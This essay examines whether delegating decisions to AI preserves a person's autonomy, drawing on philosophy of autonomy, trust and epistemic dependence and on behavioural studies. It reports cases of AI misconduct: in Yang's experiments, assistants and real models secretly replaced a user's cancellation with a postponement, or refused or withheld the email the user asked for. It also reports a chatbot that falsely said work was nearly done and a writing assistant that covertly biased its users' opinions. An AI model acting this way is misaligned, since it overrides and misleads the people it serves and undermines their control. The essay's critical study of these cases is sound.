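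Both sides can approve of the patient's choice but disagree about what her consent achieves. If delegating exercises her autonomy, the consent she gave in May still covers a prescription in November. If delegating suspends her autonomy, somebody should keep asking whether she wants it back. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, gives a reason to ask, because a user may be entirely satisfied after a system has gradually taken over her judgment. Her satisfaction is therefore not evidence that the decisions are still hers.

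### Procedural and relational theories

In procedural theories of autonomy, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how a person relates to it, whatever she chooses. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may wish that her craving for a cigarette did not move her to smoke, and if she smokes anyway, she acts against her own will. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account in the 1970s and 1980s, adding that manipulation or deception must not have distorted the person's reflection. He accepted that someone could autonomously want to live by another person's commands.

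John Christman thought such accounts gave too little weight to a person's past. He asked whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she knew how she had come to have it.

Relational theories explain a person's autonomy in terms of their relationships with other people. According to some of these theories, people become autonomous through others, such as parents and teachers who encourage them to form opinions. These theories do not treat dependence in itself as a loss of autonomy. A patient, for example, may think more clearly about her treatment because she has a good doctor. Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that autonomy partly consists in having power over one's own life. On her account, a woman who willingly lives under her husband's complete control is not autonomous, even if she has thought about it and would choose the same life again.

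Three versions of the heart patient show where the theories differ. All three women are happy to let the clinic's rule decide.

| Patient | Does she endorse her choice? (Frankfurt) | Would she accept how she came to it? (Christman) | Does she have the power to do otherwise? (Oshana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can decide for herself at any visit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A health app has secretly played on her fear of illness for years | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
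| Her insurer drops anyone who departs from the rule | Yes | Yes | No |

Oshana is mainly concerned with whole lives, so applying her account to one medical decision stretches it a little.

Critics of Frankfurt's account object that it gives no grounds for concern about the second patient, or about anyone else whose contentment results from manipulation. Critics of Oshana's account object that accepting it means overruling women who have thought hard about their lives and say they are living as they want to. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a clinic can still offer every patient the first patient's terms, which satisfy all three theories.

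### Relying on people who know more

Wolff's standard is very demanding because nobody can check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence, as long as she has good reason to think somebody else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

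This supports the patient who follows her doctor. Whether it also supports a patient who follows an algorithm depends on who has the evidence. A risk model has weights but probably doesn't have reasons for believing anything. The people who tested it do have reasons, so the patient can depend on them, much as a cook depends on whoever calibrated her oven thermometer. In a later article, Hardwig added that such dependence requires experts to be honest as well as competent. If the model is commercial, the patient also depends on the honesty of a company that profits from good test results.

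A patient also learns less from a program's test record than from a good expert. Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 95 percent of patients overall, but the figure is 98 percent for the nine-tenths with common illnesses and only 68 percent for the rest. A woman with a rare illness who relies on the overall figure has less reason to defer than she thinks. A conscientious specialist would tell her that he had never seen a case like hers and send her to a colleague, but the program may present its answer as it does for everyone else. Hardwig's argument therefore applies to algorithms best when someone has tested them on cases like the user's and users can tell when a case is unusual.

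### Can anyone trust a machine?

Mark Ryan's 2020 article *In AI We Trust*, which shares its title with Nowotny's book, argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to act out of goodwill, and others require it to be responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks AI systems meet neither requirement. On what he calls the rational account, trusting someone just means predicting that they will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He worries that talk of "trustworthy AI" diverts attention from the developers and organisations who should answer for its failures.

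Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied in 2021 to a similar argument about medical AI. They said a doctor trusts a program if she relies on it with little monitoring, whether or not the program has motives. This is close to Taddeo's account of trust as delegation without supervision. Ryan could accept that doctors do this and still refuse to call it trust. The dispute is partly about a word, but his point about responsibility holds either way, because a patient can sue a hospital, while being angry with a risk score is useless.

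The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would say that her anger still makes sense. His *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust people can have in objects, in which they stop asking whether the object will work. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and a man who trusts his online calendar goes to the appointments it lists. Nguyen argues that people make such things part of their own agency, so a failure can feel like a betrayal, as it can when their own memory fails. He also warns that people can be too quick to make something part of their agency.

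One objection is that a climber whose rope snaps is unlucky rather than betrayed, because only people can betray her. Nguyen can grant that the rope did nothing wrong, since he is explaining why its failure shakes her more than the failure of a tool she had been watching.

If he is right, depending on a system can extend a person's agency, as defenders of delegation think. But unlike a rope, an AI system may also serve someone other than its user. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms that represent third parties' interests are not impartial extensions of the self, though people often see them that way. For example, someone who stops questioning an AI shopping assistant may be letting a retailer's interests shape her decisions.

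### Losing autonomy in one field

Most writers on AI and autonomy focus on the people a decision affects, but Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, focus on people who make decisions with an AI's help, such as doctors and judges. They argue that someone can lose autonomy in one field and keep it everywhere else. That loss may not matter if, for example, a programmer who can no longer code well alone achieves more with an assistant. They worry more about people who lose the ability to judge, or whose values change.

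Autonomy in a field requires competence, and one argument is that AI can undermine this autonomy even before anyone's skills fade. A person using a good tool pays attention to the task and notices the tool only when something goes wrong. Radiologists, for example, learn to recognise when an MRI scan is failing, perhaps because the patient has not held their breath, and they stop the scan. AI systems usually give no such sign, and may report high confidence even when they are wrong about an unusual case. Their users therefore can't tell when to question them, and may move away from their own goals while everything seems to be going smoothly.

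Autonomy also requires that a person's values be her own. Buijsman and colleagues take a historical view like Christman's and propose that, at minimum, she must be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't ask whether the change suits her. They cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant secretly favoured one side, and people who used it tended to argue for that side. Their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it didn't.

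Buijsman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its mistakes after they lost access to it. Both experiments are good evidence that influence can go unnoticed, but neither followed people for long, and both measured opinions and errors, which change more easily than values. Buijsman and colleagues admit they are extrapolating when they suggest that small shifts build up over years.

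Their minimum condition is also hard to apply. People absorb values from parents and friends without noticing, and few would call all of those values inauthentic. If it is enough that a person could in principle find out about an influence, almost any influence meets the condition, including an assistant's bias, because she could read a study of it. The scale of an influence may matter more than awareness of it. A friend influences a few people, while a company can change what millions of people hear by updating its assistant once.

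They suggest several remedies. Software could warn users when a case looks unlike the data the model learned from, though they acknowledge that researchers have yet to test whether such warnings help. Designers could also slow people down when reflection would help, or give the person and the AI separate tasks, so that nobody's main job is to catch the machine's mistakes. In a follow-up, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), they argue that an AI's role in a decision remains crucial even when users can see how uncertain the AI is.

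### What people choose

Researchers have also asked how much control over decisions people want. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants bet on either a person's or a statistical model's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster, which the researchers called algorithm aversion.

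Three years later, they found that giving people a little control over a model's forecasts largely overcame their reluctance to use it. Participants predicted students' test results using either their own forecasts or a model's. In one experiment, about half chose the model when they had to accept its figures unchanged, and roughly 70 percent chose it when they could adjust them. Whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two made almost no difference. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made better predictions, because they stayed closer to the model than people who had rejected it.

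In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was their own estimate, and experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail.

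*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which people had to weigh control directly against results. The paper gives a total of 841 participants, but the groups add up to 631. Each participant compared an algorithm with a human expert. In the investment experiments, the algorithm and the expert each offered a return of either 3 or 21 percent, and each either asked for approval or invested the money automatically. In the dating experiment, they each picked a partner with 75 or 95 percent accuracy, and each either let the participant decide or did not. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

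| Average preference for the algorithm | When it offered worse → better results | When it offered no control → control |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.6 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 3.1 → 5.1 | No clear effect |
| Imagined date | 2.9 → 4.2 | 2.7 → 4.4 |

People readily gave up control over an investment but wanted to choose their own dates. This may be because investors want control only as a way to make money, while people looking for a partner also want to make the choice themselves. The comparison is rough because the better investment paid seven times as much as the worse one, whereas the better matchmaker was only somewhat more accurate. People might also be less willing to give up control over their savings than over a pound the researchers had just given them.

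Participants showed no general dislike of algorithms, though they slightly preferred a human matchmaker. Schaap and colleagues conclude that the public may easily adopt technology that reduces its control, as long as the results are good. Defenders of delegation can cite this as evidence that people hand over decisions for sensible reasons. The finding doesn't show that they would still be content years later.

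### Feeling in control

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, they asked participants for video diaries and interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable. One credited it with speeding up her career and raising her pay, and another with helping her leave a religious cult.

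That second woman had also asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her far more than it had harmed her. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice was also unbothered. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. People like him rely on AI without trusting it, so efforts to make AI more trustworthy might not change how much they use it.

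The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. One woman, who had lost a parent and become estranged from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". A teacher with many friends used his mainly for paperwork and felt no more powerful in general. Some participants feared they were losing mental sharpness, and few felt better able to influence employers, governments or the technology itself.

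Google funded the study and employed some of the researchers. The study recruited only daily users, so it missed people who had tried chatbots, been disappointed and given up. Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. It is easier to confirm that a man fixed a door with a chatbot's help than that a woman is right to feel she is fulfilling more of her potential.

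In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer showed that people can feel they have control where they have none. She sold office workers one-dollar tickets in a football lottery, letting some choose their ticket and handing the others one. Choosing could not affect the odds, but when a colleague later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Langer called this the illusion of control. It makes some of the earlier results ambiguous, because a forecaster who can move a model's figure by two points has some control over the decision, but perhaps much less than she feels she has.

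People can also lose control to an AI assistant while still feeling in control. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people in the United States manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. They first used an assistant to write a letter recommending the company to other investors. When the main investor pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 people, it instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change.

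Forty-five of those 60 people sent the suspension letter. In a comparison group whose assistant did as they asked, 53 of 60 sent a real cancellation. Yet the two groups gave nearly the same ratings for how much the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds, and they were about equally confident in their decisions.

Some of the 45 may have welcomed the change. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, and the other 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Of the 60 people whose assistant had followed their instructions, 26 also said they wanted a suspension. Yang asked only after the letters had gone, so nobody knows how many people had noticed the difference. The assistant's replies were also scripted, and participants had to ask for changes because they couldn't edit the letter themselves.

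Real models can behave similarly. Yang had six of them discuss a stock market launch with a simulated founder, who decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the email as instructed nine times. They refused or held it back 45 times, and 36 times they wrote one that only postponed the launch. Yang designed the conversation to create this conflict, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But a person who received one of those 36 emails would have had to read it closely to notice that the model had changed her decision.

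### Conditions for keeping one's autonomy

Based on these arguments, it seems someone can hand over a decision and keep her autonomy if four conditions are met. The system has to serve her own aims, she needs a real alternative to using it, and she has to be able to see when it fails and take the decision back.

The condition about aims comes from the procedural theories. The patient must accept the system's goal without having been tricked into it. She must also know that she has delegated something. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that any transfer of decisions to an AI be explicit and intended, and generally not secret. Yang's suspension letter breaks this condition because it replaced the user's plan with the assistant's.

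By Hardwig's argument, deferring to a system is rational while a person has good reason to think it is reliable. Its failures need to be visible so that she can find out when that reason no longer holds. She doesn't need to understand how it works. A warning that her case is unusual might be enough, or a regular comparison of the system's answers with what happened.

Oshana's account requires a real alternative, which the patient with the strict insurer lacks. The alternative has to be good enough that she could reasonably choose it. A right to refuse a risk score is worth little if the clinic then refuses to treat her.

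The patient also has to be able to change her mind, since consent given once can't cover everything she may later want. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that designers should treat support for resuming a task as a basic function, and that organisations should measure how well people work unaided. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a review of 695 incidents, found that what people could see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was set up, not on which model it used. Users needed controls between delegating everything and switching the agent off, but few products offered them.

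Wolff would object that the patient is still acting on someone else's judgment. But she could go back to using her own whenever she wanted to, and she would know when she had reason to.

A Swedish approach to breast cancer screening fits these conditions well. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested replacing one of them with an AI that reads the images independently. Among 55,581 women, one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Buijsman and colleagues recommend this division of work because the radiologist still does the whole task herself.

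The program is meant to find cancers early, which is what the radiologist and her patients want. When its reading differs from hers, doctors look into the case, so they catch many of the program's mistakes. The clinic learns of cancers that both readers missed only if it keeps track of women who fall ill between screenings. The radiologist still reads the scans herself, so she stays in practice and has her own reading to rely on if she thinks the program is wrong. The clinic can go back to having two radiologists read each scan as long as it still has enough of them.

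NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them, fails most of the conditions. A doctor might welcome it at first because she doesn't want to feed an addiction. But the system uses records of all the medicines a patient has bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. It doesn't account for why the patient bought them, so the doctor may not realise that a high score is a mistake. The company that sells the system tells doctors not to refuse treatment because of a score alone. Yet according to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers, lose their licences and even face prosecution.

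The doctor therefore can't safely return to her own judgment if she comes to distrust the scores. Her aim may also change from treating pain responsibly to protecting her licence. If she could record that the tablets were for a dog, and prescribe without risking her career, she would have much more control over the decision, even with the same score.
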